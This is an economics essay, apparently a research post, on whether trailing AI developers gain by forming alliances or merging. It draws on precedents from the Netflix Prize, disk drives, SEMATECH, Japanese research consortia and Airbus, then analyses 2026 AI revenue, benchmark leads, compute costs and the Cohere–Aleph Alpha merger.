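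The Netflix Prize was almost winner-take-all, because the runner-up in the final received nothing. Netflix did pay progress prizes of $50,000 in 2007 and 2008, but it required the winners to publish their methods, which let their rivals catch up.

BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, the team that won the $1 million Netflix Prize, formed through two mergers. The table shows the leading teams' public scores.

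| Date | Team | Members | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | BellKor | Three researchers from AT&T | 8.43% |
| 2008 | BellKor in BigChaos | BellKor and two Austrians | 9.44% |
| June 2009 | BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | The same five and two Canadians | 10.05% |
| Last half hour, July 2009 | BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | The same seven | 10.09% |
| Last minutes, July 2009 | The Ensemble | Members of dozens of teams | 10.10% |

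The first mergers in the Netflix Prize involved the leading team. BellKor was ahead in 2007 but still merged with strong rivals, because no one would win the $1 million until a team improved on the accuracy of Netflix's own system by 10%. This resembles the earlier example of a minimum scale, except that here even the leader fell short of it.

*Netflix Challenge Ends, But Winner Is in Doubt* (The New York Times, 2009) reported that once BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos had passed 10%, the other teams had 30 days to beat it. Any team still below 10% would get nothing unless it found partners, and because the best score would win, the contest was almost fully decisive. Under those conditions, merging should benefit the laggards if together they can match the leader. According to *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (Fortune, 2009), nearly all the other top teams joined The Ensemble. One of the groups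 behind it, the Grand Prize Team, had attracted members by offering shares of the prize in proportion to the accuracy each added, much like the proportional rule that Boudreau and Sanders analysed.

The Ensemble took the lead in the Netflix Prize with about a day to go. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos drew level 24 minutes before the close, and The Ensemble went ahead again with four minutes left (KDnuggets, 2009).

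However, the public scores covered only half of the ratings Netflix had withheld. The other half decided the prize, so that teams couldn't win by tuning their predictions to the leaderboard. On that half both teams had an error of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. The rules gave a tie to the earlier entry, so The Ensemble lost because it had submitted 20 minutes later. (Fortune gives 24 minutes, which seems to be the time between the winning entry and the close.) AT&T took part of the $1 million prize because two of the winners had worked on the problem on company time, and their partners shared the rest.

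The teams mostly pooled predictions. Two of the best single methods were matrix factorisation, with an error of 0.8914, and a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, with an error of 0.8990. A weighted average of the two had an error of about 0.88, so adding the weaker method raised the improvement on Cinematch from about 6% to about 7.5%.

Blending works because different methods make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If two methods are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the error by √((1 + ρ)/2). The figures above imply a correlation of roughly 0.93, at which averaging cuts the error by 1.8%, compared with 13% at a correlation of 0.5. A gain of 1.8% still mattered in a contest where the target was 10%, and teams kept adding methods. BellKor's 2007 entry already blended 107 sets of predictions.

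Merging was also unusually easy. The seven winners first met in person at the award ceremony. Each partner's predictions could go into the blend, so none of them had to abandon a line of research, and the mergers avoided the loss of independent attempts that can make merging unattractive.

Two AI developers could combine the answers of their models in a similar way, but customers would have to pay for running both. The developers have no comparably simple way to turn two models with different designs into one better model. Netflix used matrix factorisation and the Boltzmann machine in its service but not the full winning blend, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work.

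### Disk-drive makers behind the leader

Makers of disk drives, most of them working alone, raced to fit more data onto each square inch of disk. The leader could charge more or win customers from its rivals, but others could still sell drives, so there were smaller prizes for trailing companies.

In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that disk drive makers behind the leader innovated more than the leader did in the 1970s and 1980s. The pattern held after he controlled for technological opportunity, access to finance, and firms entering and leaving the industry. It was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers and at times when there were many entrants. A firm has less reason to react to any one rival in those cases, so the weaker pattern is some evidence that firms were responding to their position in the race.

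Lerner concluded that the results agree with Reinganum's prediction that challengers invest more than an incumbent with profits to lose. But according to Franco and Filson's summary of his findings in *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (2000), laggards close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further back were more likely to leave the industry. Those exits look more like the discouragement effect.

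Igami later tested Reinganum's mechanism more directly, using data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to estimate why established firms were slower than new ones to adopt a new generation of drives. The established firms had lower costs and strong reasons to act first, but the new drives would have replaced sales of their old ones. This effect, called cannibalisation, accounted for at least 51% of their delay.

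Another explanation for Lerner's pattern is that copying the leading technology is easier than advancing it. Knowledge spread quickly in this industry because employees left to start their own companies. Franco and Filson count 40 such spin-outs between 1977 and 1997, including all five firms that first introduced a major new disk size in that period. These firms had often learned from their founders' former employers, so they were challengers but not technically behind. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in much the same way.

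Franco and Filson also estimated that firms far behind the best available storage density were less likely to survive. A firm at 25% of the best density had about a 75% chance of surviving until the next year, while a firm at 75% had about an 84% chance. If those chances stayed the same for five years, 24% of the lower-density firms would survive, compared with 42% of the higher-density firms.

In *Differentiation variation selection*, Carroll, McKendrick and colleagues studied the disk drive industry from 1956 to 1998. Like Lerner, they found that a technology leader was less likely to innovate in the following year than the firms right behind it. But they also found that laggards disappeared more slowly than expected in a winner-take-all race, and the usual explanations, such as firms settling into different niches, didn't account for this very well.

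Many laggards in the hard disk drive industry eventually sold to rivals. Wu (2011), in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry*, reports that the number of makers fell from ten around 2000 to three in 2011. Maxtor bought Quantum in 2001, Hitachi bought IBM's disk-drive business, Seagate bought Maxtor in 2006 and Toshiba bought Fujitsu's business in 2009. Industry experts told Wu that the sellers were technological laggards. Within five years of buying Quantum, Maxtor had itself become a laggard that needed a buyer. This is one case, and Maxtor may have been in trouble for reasons other than the purchase.

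In Wu's figures for 2005 to 2010, companies whose best desktop drives were above the median added an average of 124 gigabytes per quarter, compared with 99 for those below it. The catching up that Lerner saw may therefore have faded as the industry matured. But I would not rely on this comparison, because the quarterly figures vary so much that the difference could be chance, and because an equal percentage improvement adds more gigabytes to a larger drive.

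### Japan's VLSI project and SEMATECH

Chip makers have gone further than disk-drive makers in sharing research. In the mid-1970s, Japan's electronics companies feared that IBM's next computers would leave them behind. From 1976 to 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part in a government project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which packs many more circuits onto a chip. The government lent about two fifths of the roughly ¥70 billion budget, and the companies had to repay the loans only if the results made money.

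The five companies sent researchers to a joint laboratory to work on shared manufacturing problems, such as drawing finer circuits. They developed their products outside the laboratory, and each kept the profits from the chips it sold. The project led to about 1,000 patents, and in the 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips. It is hard to say how much the project contributed to this, because the companies were also investing heavily on their own, and nearly all of Japan's main chip makers took part, which leaves no good comparison group.

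By 1987 American chipmakers were losing ground, and 14 of them, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. According to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), it had a budget of about $200 million a year, just under half of it from the Defense Department. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent about 220 of the consortium's 400 technical employees. SEMATECH could not sell chips, so members shared manufacturing knowledge but still competed for customers.

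The fixed dues limited free-riding, but they were hard on small companies. A company with $50 million in chip sales would have paid 2% of its sales, while one with $3 billion would have paid only 0.5%. At first, equipment makers that developed products with SEMATECH's help could not sell them to non-members for a year. SEMATECH dropped this rule in 1991 after non-members and the equipment makers complained. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, objecting that SEMATECH now gave much of its money to equipment makers instead of developing better chipmaking processes.

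Irwin and Klenow tested whether SEMATECH made its members do more research or let them do the same research for less money. They compared members' research spending, as a share of sales, with that of other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993. Membership lowered this share by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. The middle of that range amounts to a reduction of about $300 million a year across all members, which supports the view that they did the same research for less money.

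Their model shows how this could happen. If 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government matches the total, the consortium's budget equals 28% of one member's sales. When a member's total research spending, including its dues, falls by 1.4% of sales, its own research has fallen by 2.4% of sales. Each dollar that SEMATECH spent therefore replaced only about 9 cents of a member's own research. But each dollar of dues gave the member access to $28 of research, which saved it about $2.40. Without the government's money, the saving would have been about $1.20, so joining would still have saved a member slightly more than it cost.

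*SEMATECH Revisited*, a reassessment from 2003, calls the effect that Irwin and Klenow estimated small and only marginally significant. But most of their estimates are around three standard errors from zero, though the true uncertainty may be larger because their data cover only six of the 14 members. Of the five members that replied when Irwin and Klenow asked them directly, three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending and two said it had lowered it.

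If Irwin and Klenow are right, SEMATECH resembled the mergers that raise laggards' profits without making them more likely to win. Members' profits rose relative to outsiders' by 5 to 7% of sales, but the effects on investment and productivity were too uncertain to interpret. The American chip industry recovered in these years, and some people credited SEMATECH. Irwin and Klenow point to other likely causes: a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan, and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors.

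### What made Japanese consortia productive

Finding out which features of a consortium matter requires comparing several of them. Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* examines about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992, after the VLSI project. Patent officials identified the types of patent that matched each consortium's goals. The researchers then counted how many of these patents the members took out before, during and after the project, and compared the members with similar companies that had not joined.

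Members' patenting rose more than outsiders' did. The gain was about 5% in the strictest comparison, which controlled for lasting differences between companies and between projects. This is modest, and patents are an imperfect measure of progress, but the companies' research spending would not explain the gain.

The timing suggests that consortium members held something back. Their advantage over outsiders shrank as the typical consortium ended and grew again afterwards. Until 1990, patents that came directly from a consortium's research usually belonged to the consortium, so a member with a useful discovery had a reason to wait and patent it alone. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that many did. Companies also told them about running parallel projects in-house when the research looked commercially promising. A trailing AI developer in a joint project would face the same temptation, and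 it could hide a discovery more easily because it wouldn't need a patent to profit from it.

Consortia did better when their members worked on similar technologies, which makes it easier for members to use one another's results. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity was associated with about 14% more patents. An equal increase in how often members competed in the same product markets was associated with about 8% fewer, though this result disappeared in some tests. Both results fit the model by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, in which joint research is worth more when knowledge spreads easily and less when it helps a competitor. Two developers of general-purpose AI models would work on similar technologies and compete in the same markets, so the two effects would oppose each other.

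Consortia were also more productive when they did basic research, which is further from the products their members sell. Budget size made little difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara take this to mean that a consortium's design matters more than its funding. However, they had to assume that members split each budget equally, and errors in that assumption could hide a real effect of funding.

An earlier paper, *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997), found that companies that joined consortia often spent more on research and got more out of it. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, spent less. One possible reason is that the Japanese government tried to bring together companies with complementary skills that were not direct rivals, whereas SEMATECH's members were all chip makers with similar problems, and much of what they shared was work each would otherwise have repeated.

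### Airbus

Airbus is the best-known case of weaker producers forming a lasting alliance. In 1970 American companies dominated the market for large airliners, and no European manufacturer sold enough aircraft to cover the cost of developing a full range. A French and a German company founded Airbus that year. A Spanish company joined in 1971, and British Aerospace joined in 1979 with a 20% stake.

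The Airbus partners were competing for a share of a market with room for two or three manufacturers. They pooled design, production and sales, and divided the work and profits roughly according to their stakes. The British made wings and the Germans made much of the fuselage. Airbus remained an alliance of separate companies for three decades, and each partner also earned money as a supplier to it. It became a single company in 2001. In 2003, 33 years after its founding, it delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time.

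European governments supported Airbus for longer than most private investors would have. They lent it much of the cost of developing its aircraft, and Airbus repaid them from sales, so they carried much of the loss if an aircraft sold badly. A 1992 agreement with the United States limited this support to a third of development costs for new projects. If an aircraft has an even chance of success and the loan must be repaid only if it succeeds, a loan of that size lowers the manufacturer's expected development cost by about a sixth, before interest. The World Trade Organization later ruled that some of the loans were unlawful subsidies, and also ruled against American support for Boeing.

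Boeing's lead also grew more slowly than an AI leader's might. Airliners stay in production for decades, so a late entrant with a good aircraft could still find buyers. A trailing AI developer that took 33 years to catch up would lose any race that people now expect.

### Missing failures and public money

Alliances that fail early are more easily forgotten than those that last, which leave histories and data behind. If half of all alliances succeeded, but historians recorded every success and only one failure in five, the recorded success rate would be 83%.

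In 1973, while Airbus was developing its first aircraft, the French computer maker CII, Germany's Siemens and the Dutch company Philips formed an alliance called Unidata to compete with IBM. It collapsed two years later, after the French government decided to merge CII with Honeywell's French business. Airbus and Unidata both involved European governments and weaker producers, so these two factors aren't enough to explain why Airbus lasted.

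U.S. Memories was a 1989 plan by seven American companies to make memory chips together. They gave up in January 1990 because too few computer makers would invest. All seven shared manufacturing research through SEMATECH, but making chips together would have cost far more and competed directly with existing suppliers.

Even a complete list of alliances would still give biased evidence, because companies choose whether to join. Branstetter and Sakakibara tried to include every government-sponsored consortium of their period, but the companies in them already had strong research departments. Comparing the same company across several consortia partly corrects for this, but it can't show how a weak company that nobody invited would have done if it had joined.

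Public money makes it harder to tell whether cooperation caused the successes. Governments paid for two fifths of the VLSI project and nearly half of SEMATECH, and carried much of the risk at Airbus. The same money might have helped the companies as much if each had received its share separately. Governments also tend to support industries they consider important, and may help them in other ways, as the United States did for chip makers through its trade agreement with Japan. Of these cases, only the Netflix teams joined forces without a subsidy, and they had little to lose except their time.

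## How concentrated the AI prize is and what catching up costs

The markets for airliners and memory chips supported several profitable companies, while the runner-up in the Netflix Prize got nothing. AI falls between these extremes, and revenue figures and changes in which developer leads show roughly where. The case for trailing developers to cooperate also depends on how much it costs to compete.

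### Who earns the money

Anthropic's annualised revenue in autumn 2026 was about $81 billion and OpenAI's was about $70 billion, counted by the same method. China's six leading AI companies together earned about 10% as much as those two combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic therefore had about 49% of the eight companies' revenue, OpenAI 42%, and the Chinese companies an average of 1.5% each. These figures overstate the two leaders' share of the whole market because they leave out Google, Amazon, Meta and every smaller developer.

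Revenue has grown quickly but unevenly. You and Bye calculated that the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. But OpenAI's annualised revenue, by its own method, stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November. Its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

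First place has not brought large profits either. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but its costs jumped and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). *Three theses on AI value capture* (Garicano and Saa-Requejo) compares the leading developers to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI put all its revenue from the scanner into staying ahead, and by 1980 it needed a rescue.

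Different companies have gained on OpenAI in the consumer and business markets. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reports that Google took consumers from OpenAI in late 2025, and that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses by the following spring. Several business customers told Axios they avoid long commitments to one model so they can switch.

### How often the lead changes hands

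The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the record score passed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times from March 2025 to June 2026. Google held the record twice, for only 16 and 23 days. OpenAI held it for 91% of the time between the first change and the last, and no trailing developer ever held it.

OpenAI stayed in front mainly by replacing its own models. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, but that no model since has led for much more than three months.

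Some of these lead changes are too small to mean much. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026 with a score of 162.5 against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, but each score has a margin of error of about three points. In another version of Epoch's data, GPT-5.5 Pro is slightly ahead. By late November, the two companies' best public models were level at about 174, according to Parekh.

The next table shows the best model from each of eight other developers in Epoch's data of 1 September 2026. The last column shows how much earlier any developer first released a model that scored at least as high.

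| Developer | Best model | Score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 14 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 16 |

The top six are so close that their order is uncertain, since an error of 2.5 points equals about two months of progress. The order also changes quickly. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers, behind Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai as well as the two leaders. Three months later, Google was close behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known developer, is further behind than these six. In April 2026, it reached a level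 that OpenAI had reached in December 2024.

### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI has measured the average lag of the best open-weight models twice. It was three months, or about 7 index points, in October 2025, and four months, or 8 points, in May 2026. The best models have been improving by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The measured lag is shorter because closed models improve in jumps, and the first one to pass a given score usually passes it by several points.

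yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example based on the index from Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51 in June, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had already reached 60.

The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Britain's AI safety institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to stay in "perpetual catch-up", but warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities they lack.

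Public benchmarks may overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. A reader replying to Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay cited a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro as evidence that Chinese open-weight models are falling further behind and that their developers' own results look inflated. If the reader is right, the lag is longer than these averages suggest.

### How far open models hold down prices

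Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the leaders can't raise prices very far, because switching to another model takes little more than a change of settings. They compare MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that cost $1.15 per million output tokens (the chunks of text a model produces), with Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $25. The cheaper model scored 8 points lower on Epoch's index, and closed models had reached its level ten months earlier.

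In July 2026, the median open-weight model cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, according to the investor Tunguz. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less. An update of that model at the end of July scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2, which was then almost eight months old.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, the price roughly halves in four months, the average lag of open-weight models. More efficient algorithms account for a factor of about 3 a year, so competition does not explain the whole fall.

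The newest capabilities are less exposed to competition from open-weight models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI charged $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, 2.5 times the price of its previous top model. Even so, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost per task, partly because it used fewer tokens. By late November, OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models had the same list price. Competition between these two leaders probably limits the prices of the strongest models more than open-weight models do.

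A trailing developer can therefore find customers by selling previous-generation capability cheaply, but it has to compete with every other developer that has reached that level. This is close to the case Gilbert described, in which rivals with the same technology cut prices until neither makes a profit.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Today's market may be weak evidence about a later stage in which AI does most AI research. Garicano and Saa-Requejo themselves treat a model that improves itself as the extreme exception to their argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. A prospectus is partly a sales document, but it also has to warn investors of real risks.

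There are some signs of acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, has been doubling roughly every month, though this doesn't measure how much faster they work. Using figures published by OpenAI, Parekh estimates that its models' ability to predict text improved about five times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years combined. An unreleased model does even better. But OpenAI's spending on compute also rose steeply, which could explain much of the improvement.

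Epoch AI's trend up to June 2026 implied a record score of about 164 to 174 for mid-November. The actual record of 174 is at the top of that range, so it is weak evidence of a faster pace.

A trailing developer's ability to catch up depends partly on whether it can use the same AI help as the leader. Suppose the leader improves by 14 points a year and a laggard is four months behind, or a little under 5 points. If AI doubles the leader's pace but not the laggard's, the gap after a year is almost 19 points, and the laggard would need another 16 months to reach the level the leader has by then. If both double their pace, the gap stays a little under 5 points, a distance the laggard can cover in two months. Leaders now sell their best public models to almost anyone, including rivals, but they could keep the most useful research systems to themselves.

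### What it costs to compete

The price of a single training run is a poor measure of the cost of competing. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected the costs of the leading training run and the leading compute cluster from their past growth, a factor of 2.4 a year for training runs and 1.9 for clusters.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading compute cluster |
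|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The training figures include hardware and electricity but not salaries. They are much lower than some other forecasts. Dario Amodei, for example, expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

Anthropic spends $1.1 billion on compute about every ten days, based on its third-quarter rate of almost $10 billion. Much of that goes to serving customers, but a developer also pays for experiments, failed runs and smaller models. Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that in spring 2026, analysts expected the four largest American cloud and internet companies to make $665 billion in capital investments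 that year.

The leaders can also raise money on a scale that few others can match. Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz. In November it offered 801 million new shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At that price, the sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees.

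Smaller developers spend far less. Reflection AI, an American start-up, has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for chips through 2029, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. That is $1.8 billion a year, less than a twentieth of Anthropic's current rate.

The five AI developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, so their use alone does not explain why chips are scarce. The world then had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, where an H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total.

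Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two thirds of the world's compute, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Amazon's own models trail, but it earns money when Anthropic rents its chips to serve more customers. Losing the race to build the best AI therefore costs such a company less than single-prize models of the race imply.

Following the leaders takes much less compute than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about an eleventh of what OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out five months after GPT-5 and scored 148, compared with GPT-5's 150. Grok 4, from what is now SpaceXAI, took about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored 147. The compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and Moonshot benefited from methods others had developed. But the comparison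 suggests that a skilled follower can make up for a large shortage of compute, and that more compute does not guarantee a lead.

### The Oxford blueprint

In November 2025, Abecassis and 28 colleagues, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, published their blueprint through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions. They propose that "AI bridge powers" work together to build the strongest AI models. These are countries with substantial AI resources, but not enough to build such models alone. They cite Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as precedents.

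The blueprint group argues that because training costs don't depend on the number of users, countries can share them and then each pay to run the model for their own people. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, published on the OECD's AI website, makes the same case. It is the group's own summary, with a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's views, so it is not an independent check on the group's figures.

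The blueprint puts compute at 1,079,000 H100 equivalents for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom). It also cites European Union plans that include more than €20 billion of commitments and five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either work outside the United States and China or originally come from outside both countries.

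Abecassis and colleagues conclude that pooled compute would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years, but that "significantly more investments are probably required to keep up with the moving frontier". They assume that the partners can keep buying advanced chips, mostly from American companies, and link data centres across borders for training, and that better methods can make up for some of the difference in spending.

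The blueprint's compute count is far from complete. OpenAI's share of the world total at the end of 2025 comes to 1.6 to 2.4 million H100 equivalents, more than the blueprint counted for the whole United States two months earlier. The blueprint's shares may be more reliable than its totals, since its data miss many clusters everywhere. It puts the EU's share at 5%, which would be about 800,000 H100 equivalents, between a third and a half of what OpenAI used. But much of the EU's capacity belongs to companies that have other uses for it.

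The gigafactories would not close the gap. Suppose they contain 500,000 chips in 2027 and each chip does the work of three H100s, making their total compute equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. If OpenAI's compute only doubles each year, which is slower than its spending has been growing, it will have the equivalent of 6 to 10 million H100s by the end of 2027. The gigafactories would then have 15% to 25% as much compute as OpenAI alone, even if the partners used them for nothing else.

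€20 billion would pay for about seven months of Anthropic's compute at its current rate of spending. If half of that compute goes to research and training, a partnership would now have to spend about $20 billion a year to match that half, and more each year as the leaders grow.

The talent figure is also weaker than it looks. It includes researchers who were born in, say, France but work for an American developer and would have to be persuaded to leave. Citations measure the influence of papers, many of them old, rather than recent experience with large training runs. The blueprint's examples of efficient development are also not equally convincing. DeepSeek was about six months behind in August 2026, but Mistral was 16 months behind in April.

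Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that a coalition could reach the frontier, since Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up despite almost unlimited resources. They suggest that middle powers instead fund a shared open-weight model one or two tiers behind the frontier. This would protect them if the leaders restricted access, and keep the market competitive. They think it is affordable partly because private investment in AI in China was only $12.4 billion in 2025, against $286 billion in the United States. The Chinese figure understates the resources available to China's developers, as the blueprint puts Chinese spending on AI infrastructure at nearly $100 billion that year.

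One reader objected that if models are becoming cheap and interchangeable, Europe should support companies that use them instead of paying for another one. Whether this is right depends on how likely the leaders are to cut off access and whether Chinese developers keep releasing their models' weights. As long as those weights are released, a coalition's model would add little to what anyone can already download.

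### Two large prizes and two thresholds

Today's market best fits the graded prize structure described at the start, but with two large prizes and many small ones. The market is fairly clearly not winner-take-all now, because revenue, test scores and users' votes all show more than one strong competitor. The value of third place is less certain without comparable revenue figures for Google.

Laggards give up less by joining forces under this structure than in the earlier example with prizes of 60, 30 and 10. Two developers with 1.5% of revenue each would lose very little if they merged and failed, and would gain a great deal if they reached the top two. But a merger that only made them a stronger third would change little. Whether the prizes will become more concentrated depends mostly on how AI affects AI research, and there is still too little evidence to tell.

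The figures also suggest that staying within about six months of the leaders probably takes at least a few billion dollars a year. No trailing developer's accounts confirm this, and Meta's results show that money alone is not enough. Competing for the lead appears to take at least tens of billions, and the amount is growing several-fold each year.

As in the earlier examples, pooling helps only partners that can reach minimum scale together but not alone. Moonshot and DeepSeek can already follow the leaders without partners. The bridge powers could probably afford to follow if they pooled their resources, which would be a large improvement on Mistral's position. However, their current commitments would not pay for a lasting place among the leaders. Meta, Amazon and SpaceXAI are more plausible partners for an attempt at the lead because they have the money and the chips.

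## Alliances and mergers among trailing AI developers in 2025 and 2026

The trailing AI developers that merged or formed alliances in 2025 and 2026 were mostly smaller than Meta, Amazon and SpaceXAI, and some were no longer trying to build the strongest models. Their arrangements range from a full merger to publishing model weights for anyone to use, and most are too recent to have produced a model. Meta, Amazon and SpaceXAI did not merge with one another in those years.

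### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere, a Toronto company founded in 2019, sells language models to businesses and governments. Aleph Alpha, founded in Germany the same year, was once the country's hope for a rival to OpenAI. On 24 April 2026 they announced a plan to combine. According to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the official release, they would pool engineers and computing resources to develop frontier models faster, and would sell "sovereign AI", which customers can run under their own control and their country's laws.

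Schwarz Digits belongs to Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, as well as part of Aleph Alpha. The group promised €500 million for Cohere's next funding round, and the merged company will offer its products on the group's cloud service, STACKIT. Schwarz is therefore both an investor and a supplier, and some of its investment may return to the group as payment for computing.

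Cohere and the smaller Aleph Alpha call their deal a merger, but a source told BetaKit that Cohere is buying Aleph Alpha (*Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play*). Mukherjee and Pasquini of Reuters also described it as a purchase, at an undisclosed price. Cohere's shareholders will own about 90% of the merged company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, according to Infinity Compliance, which cited the German newspaper Handelsblatt.

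A share swap like this fixes in advance how the gains are divided. Cohere's shareholders come out ahead if the merged company is worth over a ninth more than Cohere would have been alone. At the reported combined value of $20 billion, Aleph Alpha's shareholders would hold shares worth $2 billion. That is a high price relative to Aleph Alpha's sales, which were below €1 million in 2023 (CFi.CN, *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场*, 2026). Cohere's revenue was $240 million in 2025 (Deutscher, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, 2026).

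Cohere is mainly buying strengths it lacks. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* describes the companies as more complementary than overlapping. Cohere has the models and customers such as the Royal Bank of Canada, while Aleph Alpha has close relationships with German public bodies and knows European regulation. In comments quoted by Claw Times, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, also pointed to Aleph Alpha's work on small models and European languages.

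Aleph Alpha had already stopped developing large language models before its merger deal with Cohere. Unlike the earlier examples in which two laggards stop competing with each other, the merger therefore doesn't end an independent attempt to overtake the leaders. It also adds little to Cohere's ability to attempt this, unless it brings a lot of compute. CFi.CN reports that Schwarz is building a German data centre for 100,000 AI chips. If each chip is equivalent to three H100s, the site will have between an eighth and a fifth of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and Schwarz may need some of it for other customers.

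Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a final merger agreement on 16 September. According to Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, the merged company will keep Cohere's name and have more than 1,000 employees. Gomez will run it, and two of Aleph Alpha's leaders will become its chief operating officer and chief research officer. In April the companies planned a global headquarters in Toronto and a European one in Germany, but by September they planned dual headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Cohere (2026) announced governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty. The companies expected the deal to close by the end of the year if regulators approved, but it had apparently not closed by early December.

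Investors have backed the plan. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) reports that on 29 October, Cohere completed the first part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion, or about $5 billion. The round valued Cohere at $20.5 billion before the new money, compared with $7 billion in September 2025. Revenue growth, rather than the merger, is probably the main reason for the increase. Cohere's annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to September, which would have raised its valuation to about $18.6 billion at the same ratio of valuation to revenue.

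The funding round is large for a Canadian company but small for one competing with the leading AI developers. At Anthropic's current rate of spending on compute, $5 billion would last less than seven weeks.

### Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition

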